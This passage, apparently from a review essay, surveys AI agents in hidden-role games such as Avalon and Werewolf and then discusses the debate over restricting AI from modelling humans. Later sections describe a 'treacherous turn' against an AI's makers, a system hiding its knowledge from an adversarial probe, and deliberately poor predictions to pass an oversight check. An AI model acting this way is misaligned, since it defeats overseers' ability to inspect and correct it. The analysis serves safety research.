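DeepRole also keeps a table with a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles. After a vote or a mission, it multiplies each assignment's probability by the chance that players with those roles would have acted as they did. It then sets assignments that contradict the facts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Like those from Ataraxos's belief model in Stratego, these probabilities are calculated as if everyone else played as the program does.

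A simplified example without Merlin and the Assassin illustrates the calculation. Ann, a Resistance member, plays with Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve. Any two of the other four could be the spies, which makes six equally likely pairs. Bob and Carol go on the first mission, and it fails with one fail vote. Suppose that in the program's strategy, a lone spy fails this mission 60% of the time, and when both members are spies, each independently votes to fail it half the time. The probability of exactly one fail vote is then 0.5 if Bob and Carol are both spies, 0.6 if only one of them is, and zero if the spies are Dan and Eve.

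Somebody then proposes Ann, Dan and Eve for the next mission, and Carol votes against the team. Suppose a spy votes against a team 30% of the time if it includes her partner and 70% of the time if it has no spies, while a loyal player votes against any team half the time.

| Possible spies | At the start | After the mission | After Carol's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Carol | 16.7% | 17.2% | 26.7% |
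| Bob and Dan | 16.7% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| Bob and Eve | 16.7% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| Carol and Dan | 16.7% | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Carol and Eve | 16.7% | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Dan and Eve | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

The chance that Bob is a spy rises from 50% to 59% after the mission, and to 73% after Carol's vote. Her vote makes it less likely that she has a partner on the proposed team, which leaves Bob as the more likely spy.

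The zero for Dan and Eve follows from the rules, so it is correct whoever is playing. The other numbers depend on how spies and loyal players behave. If Carol is a person who always votes against teams that leave her out, her vote is no evidence about Bob, and his probability should stay at 59%.

### DeepRole's games with people

Serrino and colleagues ran DeepRole on ProAvalon, a website for playing Avalon, and collected 2,189 games that mixed people and copies of the program. The people could chat freely and knew which players were programs. DeepRole sent no messages and ignored the ones it received. The table shows the win rate of a fifth player who joins four people or four copies of DeepRole.

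| Fifth player's side | DeepRole joins four people | Person joins four people | DeepRole joins four copies | Person joins four copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side | 60.0% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 38.8% |
| Resistance | 51.4% | 40.3% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Spies | 67.4% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |

Serrino, an avid Avalon player, told MIT News that "bots are better partners." The most direct evidence for this is the first column, which comes from only 80 games. The 12-point lead over a human fifth player is about twice its standard error, and the separate leads for each side could easily be due to chance. The results among four copies of DeepRole come from far more games, but there the program had the advantage of playing with copies of itself. Serrino and colleagues also had no measure of how good the website's players were.

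DeepRole still did better among four people than DORA did among human-like players in seven-player Diplomacy. One likely reason is that Avalon's rules fix the teams, and a failed mission means the same thing to everyone. A Diplomacy player has to find allies without such evidence.

DeepRole also learned to hide what it knew. In one game that a human player put on YouTube, it played Merlin and voted against teams that it knew contained no spies. Serrino and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to seem ignorant. In another game, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without spies, and DeepRole, as the Assassin, identified him at the end. These are two selected games, but in them DeepRole concealed its knowledge and caught a player who concealed his badly, having learned to do both without human data.

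Designers still have to supply some human habits. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) reports exact solutions for several versions of Avalon with up to six players. The ordinary Resistance cards in a typical deck differ, so a player could test a suspect by asking which card they hold. By strong convention people don't do this, so the researchers treated the cards as identical. A program that learned from the real deck might exploit the difference.

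### What talk adds

An agent could not use a private code like those in Hanabi to talk with people, and experienced players' speech is hard to follow even for someone who speaks their language. *InMind* (2025) reports that experienced players in 30 recorded Avalon games often used expressions such as *tiao pai* and *chong piao*, whose meaning depends on context. In Werewolf, "Goldwater" means a player whom the Seer has found to be innocent. Agents that talk therefore start, as Cicero did, from a language model trained on human writing.

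A language model can use the vocabulary of the game but plays badly on its own. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. Each time it reasoned correctly that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often. A similar agent playing a Werewolf tended to attack Player 0 on the first night, so a Doctor who noticed the pattern could protect that player.

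In Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agent, a language model records what has happened, estimates each player's role, rates how far to trust each player, and writes several different statements or actions. A small second network, trained by reinforcement learning against its own past versions and against language-model agents with fixed styles, chooses one of them. Without that network, the agent's win rate against the full version fell from 30% to 23% on the Villagers' side and from 70% to 61% as a Werewolf. Removing the role estimates and varied options as well lowered it to 16% and 54%. Practice against other agents taught the system which option to choose, but the options came from a language model trained on human text.

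To test the agent with people, Xu and colleagues recruited 160 players, who each played ten games. In one setup, the agent joined six people and won 52% of its games. A person in the same seat also won 52%, and a language-model agent without the second network won 42%. The standard errors are 6 to 8 points, so the agent could be somewhat better or worse than the average participant. The participants knew which player was the agent, which may have affected how they treated it.

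*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) describes a system that generates many statements with a language model, groups them into a limited set of strategies, and uses game-theoretic methods to learn how to choose among the strategies. This makes it clearer that human text determines what a player might say, while the game determines how often to say it.

### Learning from expert players

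Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also gave their agent records of expert play. For *Multi-agent KTO*, they collected 331 Werewolf games from 17 experienced players, who wrote down their reasons for each decision. They trained a language model on these games, strategy guides and explanations of jargon, then had it play with a variety of other agents. They rewarded individual decisions, such as a vote against a Werewolf, instead of whole games, because a winning team may include someone who played badly.

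They also tested how well the model read other players in 51 games it had not trained on. The table compares its results with those of the people who played those games.

| | Villager-side votes against a Werewolf | Players placed on the correct side |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before special training | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| After the expert material | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| After playing with other agents as well | 73.8% | 78.4% |
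| Human players | 76.7% | 76.1% |

Nearly all the improvement in judging who was on which side came from the expert material. Playing with other agents improved the votes but not these judgments.

In a comparison of smaller models, practice with varied agents worked better than self-play. An agent that practiced only with copies of itself had an average win rate of 48%, slightly below the 50% of the model it started from, while an agent that practiced with varied agents averaged 53%. The self-play agent did well against closely related models but won only 44% of its games against GPT-4o, compared with 63% for the agent with varied practice.

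Fourteen people who had each played more than a thousand games then faced the larger model. When it controlled one whole side, it won 12 of 20 games, 5 of 10 as the villagers and 7 of 10 as the Werewolves. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is on a par with high-level players. The result is consistent with that, but also with a somewhat weaker or stronger model, because an evenly matched one would win 12 or more games about a quarter of the time. The fourteen also had to judge which players were human, and they were right about the model 48.9% of the time, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o. The model probably passes as a person largely because it was trained on how experts talk.

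### A language model with a table of probabilities

Language models can fail at the simple logic that DeepRole handles well. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of them Evil. A team of two fails, and then a team of two different players fails. Each failed team contains at least one Evil player, so the fifth player must be Good. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this.

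Rahimirad and colleagues' agent, GRAIL, plays a six-player version of Avalon with four Good players, two Evil ones and no special roles. It keeps its probabilities of who is Evil outside the language model. One part of the system enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil, and another uses the teams, votes and mission results to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil. The language model reads the chat and decides whether to raise each player's probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. It also writes GRAIL's messages.

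DeepRole estimates what a vote means from its own strategy, while GRAIL learned its estimates from more than 100,000 games that people played online, with their conversations left out. Between 2,500 and 5,000 games would have given nearly the same accuracy. By the definition used here, this part of GRAIL is a human model even though it contains no language. Nobody has tested the two kinds of estimate in the same games, so it is unclear how much GRAIL gains from the human records.

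In games against other programs, GRAIL won 75% of the time with the smallest language model even when it ignored the chat. A version that relied only on the chat did much worse with small models than with large ones. Rahimirad and colleagues then recruited 44 students for 15 games with GRAIL and 15 with agents based on the reasoning model o4-mini. Three agents and one person played the Good side against two people. GRAIL's side won 10 games and o4-mini's won 4. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the opponents were novices. GRAIL also judged proposed teams more accurately than the human players did, and participants rated its comments more helpful than the human players' comments.

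### Detecting and deceiving

GRAIL can't be used to study deception because it plays only the Good side. Its developers say that lying well requires a model of what others believe about the liar, which GRAIL lacks. Judging someone's role and influencing their vote are different skills. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained and measured them separately in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*.

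When Zhang and colleagues rewarded language models only for winning, the results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 at one point but ended near 0.38. Only the Assassin in Avalon improved steadily, since that role can win by identifying one player. It learned to say little during the missions and focus on the final guess.

Rewarding detection directly worked better. Because the game software records every player's true role, it can score every guess without help from people. One model's accuracy at telling the sides apart in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%, and a similar score in Werewolf rose from 46% to 65%.

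To study influence, Zhang and colleagues trained a player who knows the Werewolf's identity to steer votes toward someone else. The share of votes for the chosen target rose by 2 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. In Avalon, training models to get a group to approve or reject a team produced more consistent gains, of 11 to 21 points.

Trying to influence other players can backfire without an accurate judgment of their roles. When Zhang and colleagues told a small model on the villagers' side to plan how to influence others, without first stating its beliefs about their roles, its win rate fell from 21% to 12%. Asking it to do both raised the win rate to 34%.

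The only players these models learned to sway were language models. The study's only outside check was to have finished games rated, and the trained agents scored 2.52 out of 5 for overall play, up from 1.43. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but one of its robustness checks implies that the language model Qwen3.7-Plus supplied many of the ratings.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared deception by language models and by people. They gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts, with roles removed, of 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o and 28 among paid online participants. It named at least one of the two mafia members in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones. Random guessing would have done so in 38% and 40%, respectively.

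Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. The percentages count each game once for every day it lasted, and a difference of 7 points between samples this small could easily be due to chance. The pattern also reversed on the fourth day, although few games lasted that long. Messages averaged 110 words in the model games and 6 in the human games. Innocent and guilty copies of GPT-4o may also have been hard to tell apart because they all write alike, so a mafia member that blends in among copies of itself might be easy to spot among people.

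### Clumsy liars and unusual players

A program that judges people only by their actions has an advantage over a clumsy liar, because clumsiness often shows in actions too. DeepRole caught the human Merlin because he proposed the right teams. Loyal people who play strangely are a bigger problem, since the program may mistake an odd vote for a sign of guilt.

A designer can reduce this problem without human data by assuming that everyone sometimes acts at random. If Ann's program assumes that half of all votes are coin tosses, Carol's vote raises its estimate of the chance that Bob is a spy from 59% to 65% instead of 73%. But as with the bonus for unpredictability in self-play, the right amount of randomness has to be estimated by watching people.

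GRAIL's games offer some evidence that actions reveal less about people than about programs. Its estimates of who was Evil became very confident in late rounds against programs but stayed less certain against people. The language model's reading of the chat also made a bigger difference with people. Rahimirad and colleagues take the lower certainty as a sign that people deceive better than language models. Another possible explanation is that novices vote less consistently, so each vote carries less information.

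More discussion does not always help players identify hidden adversaries. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and Xiao in which large groups of language-model agents played Mafia. With 8 to 46 players, groups whose members all spoke at once identified the adversaries better than silent groups did. Most of that advantage disappeared when agents took turns, and in groups of 70, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones.

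Conversations in the trials with people also differed from those among friends at a table. Rahimirad and colleagues told their agents to write like college students and delayed their messages to imitate typing, but some participants still noticed they weren't talking to a person. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), one person plays Werewolf through a web page with language models in all the other seats. In a sample game, the person writes, "I am an uninformed villager," while GPT-4.1, playing a Werewolf, writes that it will focus on "alignments and voting patterns."

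Xu and colleagues' game leaves out tone of voice and facial expressions, which people rely on when they play in the same room. An agent can't learn to interpret cues such as a nervous laugh by playing this game against copies of itself.

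## Arguments about systems more capable than game players

Nearly all the evidence comes from programs that play games. An AI that designed power plants or new materials would be far more capable, and people would still have to set its tasks and check its work. Nobody has built a general-purpose AI of that kind without human data, so the debate about restricting one relies on arguments. Game experiments can test some of their premises.

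### What overseers can see inside a system

Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models changed after 2019. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, he and Kumar worried that a small design error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. In a 2021 debate with Shah, he put more weight on what overseers can learn from a system's internal workings. He thought that with 20 years of effort, researchers might be able to tell a machine's thinking about physics from its thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether its thinking about people was legitimate or manipulative. He therefore thought it safer to forbid all thinking about people, because overseers could enforce that rule.

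Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task comes closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that oversight would work. The methods he had in mind included searching a network for a component linked to deception and checking what a system would have done in other circumstances.

Garrabrant pointed out that an overseer who grades a system's reasoning also reveals how people think, whereas grading only results, such as whether a bridge design survives a simulated storm, reveals little about people. Shah agreed and guessed, with numbers he admitted making up, that grading the reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold but add only 1% in a sales system, which would already have so much.

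Garrabrant conceded that without that supervision, a system might have to search for a long time to discover how to reason, and people might not understand the result. Evidence from games supports this concern. Ataraxos bluffs in ways that experts consider far too risky. Top Diplomacy players did not find the weaknesses in DORA that let programs trained against it win reliably.

### Agents in general

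Garrabrant's rule separates reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but self-play produces systems that fit neither description. For example, Ataraxos's belief model estimates what an opponent is hiding without representing people in particular. A listener at the debate asked about such systems and suggested that an AI might attack whoever was running it just because they were an agent. Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general is "already scary, but not as scary." He was also unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. Shah said that designers who exclude reasoning about people should probably exclude general reasoning about agents too.

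Excluding all information about agents would rule out self-play against opponents, since that teaches a system about agents. Excluding only information about people would still allow a system that can bluff. DeepNash did this with a Scout in Stratego, which shows that a machine can deceive people without knowing about them.

The wider exclusion would probably also be hard to enforce. DeepNash has no separate opponent model, so an overseer looking for one might find nothing suspicious. Straka and colleagues found a component in their Generals.io agent that tracks the enemy general, but they could compare it with the general's true position on every turn. Someone overseeing a system that designs power plants would have no such record of which agents, if any, the system was reasoning about.

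Games can't test Garrabrant's central premise, that thinking about physics looks different from thinking about people. None of the game programs does both.

### Learning about people later

Shah granted that the restriction offers some protection against a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well until it can act successfully against its makers. He thought such a turn would require a model of people, so a somewhat superhuman system that knew little about them would probably fail.

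Shah expected this protection to disappear in a far more capable system. If it had goals, it might want more resources to achieve them, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them very quickly and carry out the treacherous turn. At that level, he was more afraid of a restricted AI than of one trained under human supervision, whose makers could at least hope they had taught it to try to help.

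Experiments with games can't test the premise about resources, because a poker program has nothing to gain outside the game. The evidence on learning speed is mixed. The rock-paper-scissors program learned enough in 300 rounds to beat almost every student, while Johanson and Bowling's poker methods needed around 100,000 hands before they benefited from relying heavily on their estimates.

A more capable learner would learn more from each hand, but it would still be limited by the information in the hand. In the betting game, two kinds of bettor can remain almost equally likely after 20 revealed bets, however clever the observer is. A capable system could overcome this limit by finding better sources, such as books on psychology. How quickly a system could learn about people therefore depends on its access to human writing as well as its intelligence.

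The premise that a treacherous turn requires a model of people is also doubtful. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote only that a good psychological model makes hacking, concealment and manipulation much easier. Finding a flaw in a computer program, for example, may depend more on the software than on anyone's psychology.

Garrabrant did not expect the protection to last. "I definitely don't want us to do this forever," he said, and added that human values have to enter the picture at some point. He wanted to use restricted systems for a limited period to produce science that would make a safer next step possible. His example, which he called silly, was to invent brain scanning and a computer large enough to run a huge hierarchy of simulated human advisers. He considered that much safer than training a machine to approximate the same hierarchy. Shah was willing to postpone the problem in this way,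 but he doubted that scientific ability alone would be enough to make that possible.

### Traces of people in the task

Even if designers withhold all records of human behavior, the tasks they give a system contain some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is a transit system for human passengers, and it is hard to describe that job without describing the passengers. They add that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who made them, especially if the puzzles were adapted from practical problems.

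Christiano worried in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* (2021) that an AI trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a person would say. Hiding information about people would make this harder, but he thought that some would always leak, since human artifacts reveal how their makers reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He also thought the training answers would contain enough information for the AI to work out how people see the world. He compared the approach to "security through obscurity" because it depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

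Game projects support the premise that information from people leaks into systems trained without human data. Each night Libratus received the bet sizes its professional opponents used most, and OpenAI Five's engineers built their knowledge of Dota into its rewards. These leaks probably taught the programs very little about how people think, but the psychological model BEAST shows that even a small leak can matter.

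In his 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah made the stronger claim that useful work requires information about people. He imagined all the ways an AI could behave and counted the bits of information needed to pick out the behavior people want. Each bit halves the possibilities, so 20 bits would narrow about a million possibilities to one. An instruction to avoid large side effects supplies relatively few bits. The most useful systems would need many more, and a system with that much information about what people want could model people.

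Whether this is true depends on the task. The rules of Stratego define success completely, so DeepNash needed no information about what people want. In seven-player Diplomacy, where success depends on the other players, agents trained with a human anchor scored about twice as much against people as DORA did. Shah himself mentioned AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an example of scientific work that needs little modeling of people. Running a power plant involves both kinds of task. A simulator can check temperatures and pressures, but judging whether tired staff can run the plant safely requires knowledge of people.

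### Testing what a system knows about people

To enforce a restriction, overseers need a way to measure what a system knows about people. Arbital's requirements for a behaviorist genie include a demanding version of this. The genie's designers would have to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that people have partly affected, and keep the system from creating human models elsewhere.

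Garrabrant suggested looking for something like mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If X is a fact about people and S is the internal state of the system, then

I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | S) is the uncertainty that remains once S is known. As a simple comparison, Garrabrant described checking a credit-scoring program for racial bias by trying to determine applicants' race from the last layer of its network.

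That check works because applicants differ. The tendency to reason only a step or two ahead in Nagel's guessing game is a fact about people in general, so it is the same in every training run. Its entropy, H(X), is therefore zero, and so is the mutual information, however well the system knows the fact. A comment on Christiano's essay points out that nobody can run the training process many times in worlds where humans are different.

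The comment considers using a second program, called an adversary, to read the system's internal states and try to answer questions about people. Designers would train the system so that the adversary fails. But the adversary might learn the answers on its own instead of finding them in the system. If designers prevent this by limiting the adversary's time or computing power, the system might be able to hide its knowledge from the weakened adversary. The comment leaves the problem open.

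Methods from the game studies could help with part of this problem. Because people differ, an adversary could test whether a system's internal state reveals which person it is dealing with, much as Tang and colleagues' network recognized chess players from their games.

To test a restricted system for knowledge of people in general, researchers could use agents that certainly had no human data as a baseline. DORA, for example, predicted human orders in Diplomacy from strategic skill alone. If a restricted system of similar strength predicted those orders much better, its designers would have reason to suspect a leak. Poor predictions would be less informative, because a deceptive system could predict badly on purpose. None of the game studies used its predictions this way.

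### The cost of the restriction

Christiano thought people might accept a behaviorist genie's reduced ability only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the world had become very well coordinated or a well-coordinated group had taken it over. Shah similarly thought that research on avoiding human models would matter only in a narrow set of futures. In one, a single group builds a restricted AI far ahead of everyone else and uses it to stop others from building dangerous systems. The AI would have to help without being able to consider how society would respond.

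Shah thought the approach he favored, which involved close human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant also gave his own route only a small chance, but he was not satisfied with any existing plan and argued that too few people were exploring this one.

Games provide some evidence about the disadvantage of training without human data. AlphaStar's developers got a very weak agent when they trained without it. But Straka and colleagues trained their second Generals.io agent without human games, and it was much stronger than their first. The disadvantage can therefore be small when a task has a fast simulator and a clear measure of success. It was much larger in seven-player Diplomacy.

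Some investors have put large sums into learning without human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that David Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Silver and three of the new cofounders had worked on AlphaStar, which relied heavily on human games. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for the investment firm Sequoia, describe the company's plan as "No pre-training. No imitation."

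This weakens the idea that nobody would pay to train a powerful AI without human data. But the investors expect better performance, and the plan does not prevent the system from learning about people. Huang and Lin hope the system will rediscover language and then surpass it. If it learned to talk with people through its own experience, it would also learn about them.

A restricted AI would also be less useful after training. Arbital warns that the restriction would block some obvious ways to learn what people value. In the 2021 debate, the researcher Steve Byrnes objected that an AI unable to interact with people seemed uncompetitive and unable to help much with making other AI systems safe. Shah supported a milder policy of steering AI toward tasks like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Experiments with games can't measure what companies or governments would give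 up for safety.

### Persuasion by language models

Language models are already very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In text conversations about British policy, the models shifted opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale relative to a neutral chat, while elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence relative to a neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

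This is weak evidence about restricted AI because the models had learned from human writing, which gave them English, familiarity with British politics and many examples of people arguing. Self-play provides none of these, so the study can't show how persuasive a system without them would be.

The study shows that the models' advantage came mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message on average and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human message length and speed, its effect fell to about 10 points, and the model only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation closely predicted the change in opinion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

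A machine might therefore be able to out-argue people without a detailed model of their psychology. But the model matched highly trained debaters even at human speed, and that skill may well have come from human text. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

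The finding about volume matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example because an AI that knew only engineering could still produce supporting claims faster than the city's engineers could check them. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but they were online survey volunteers discussing politics. The study did not test whether specialists would judge claims in their own field better.
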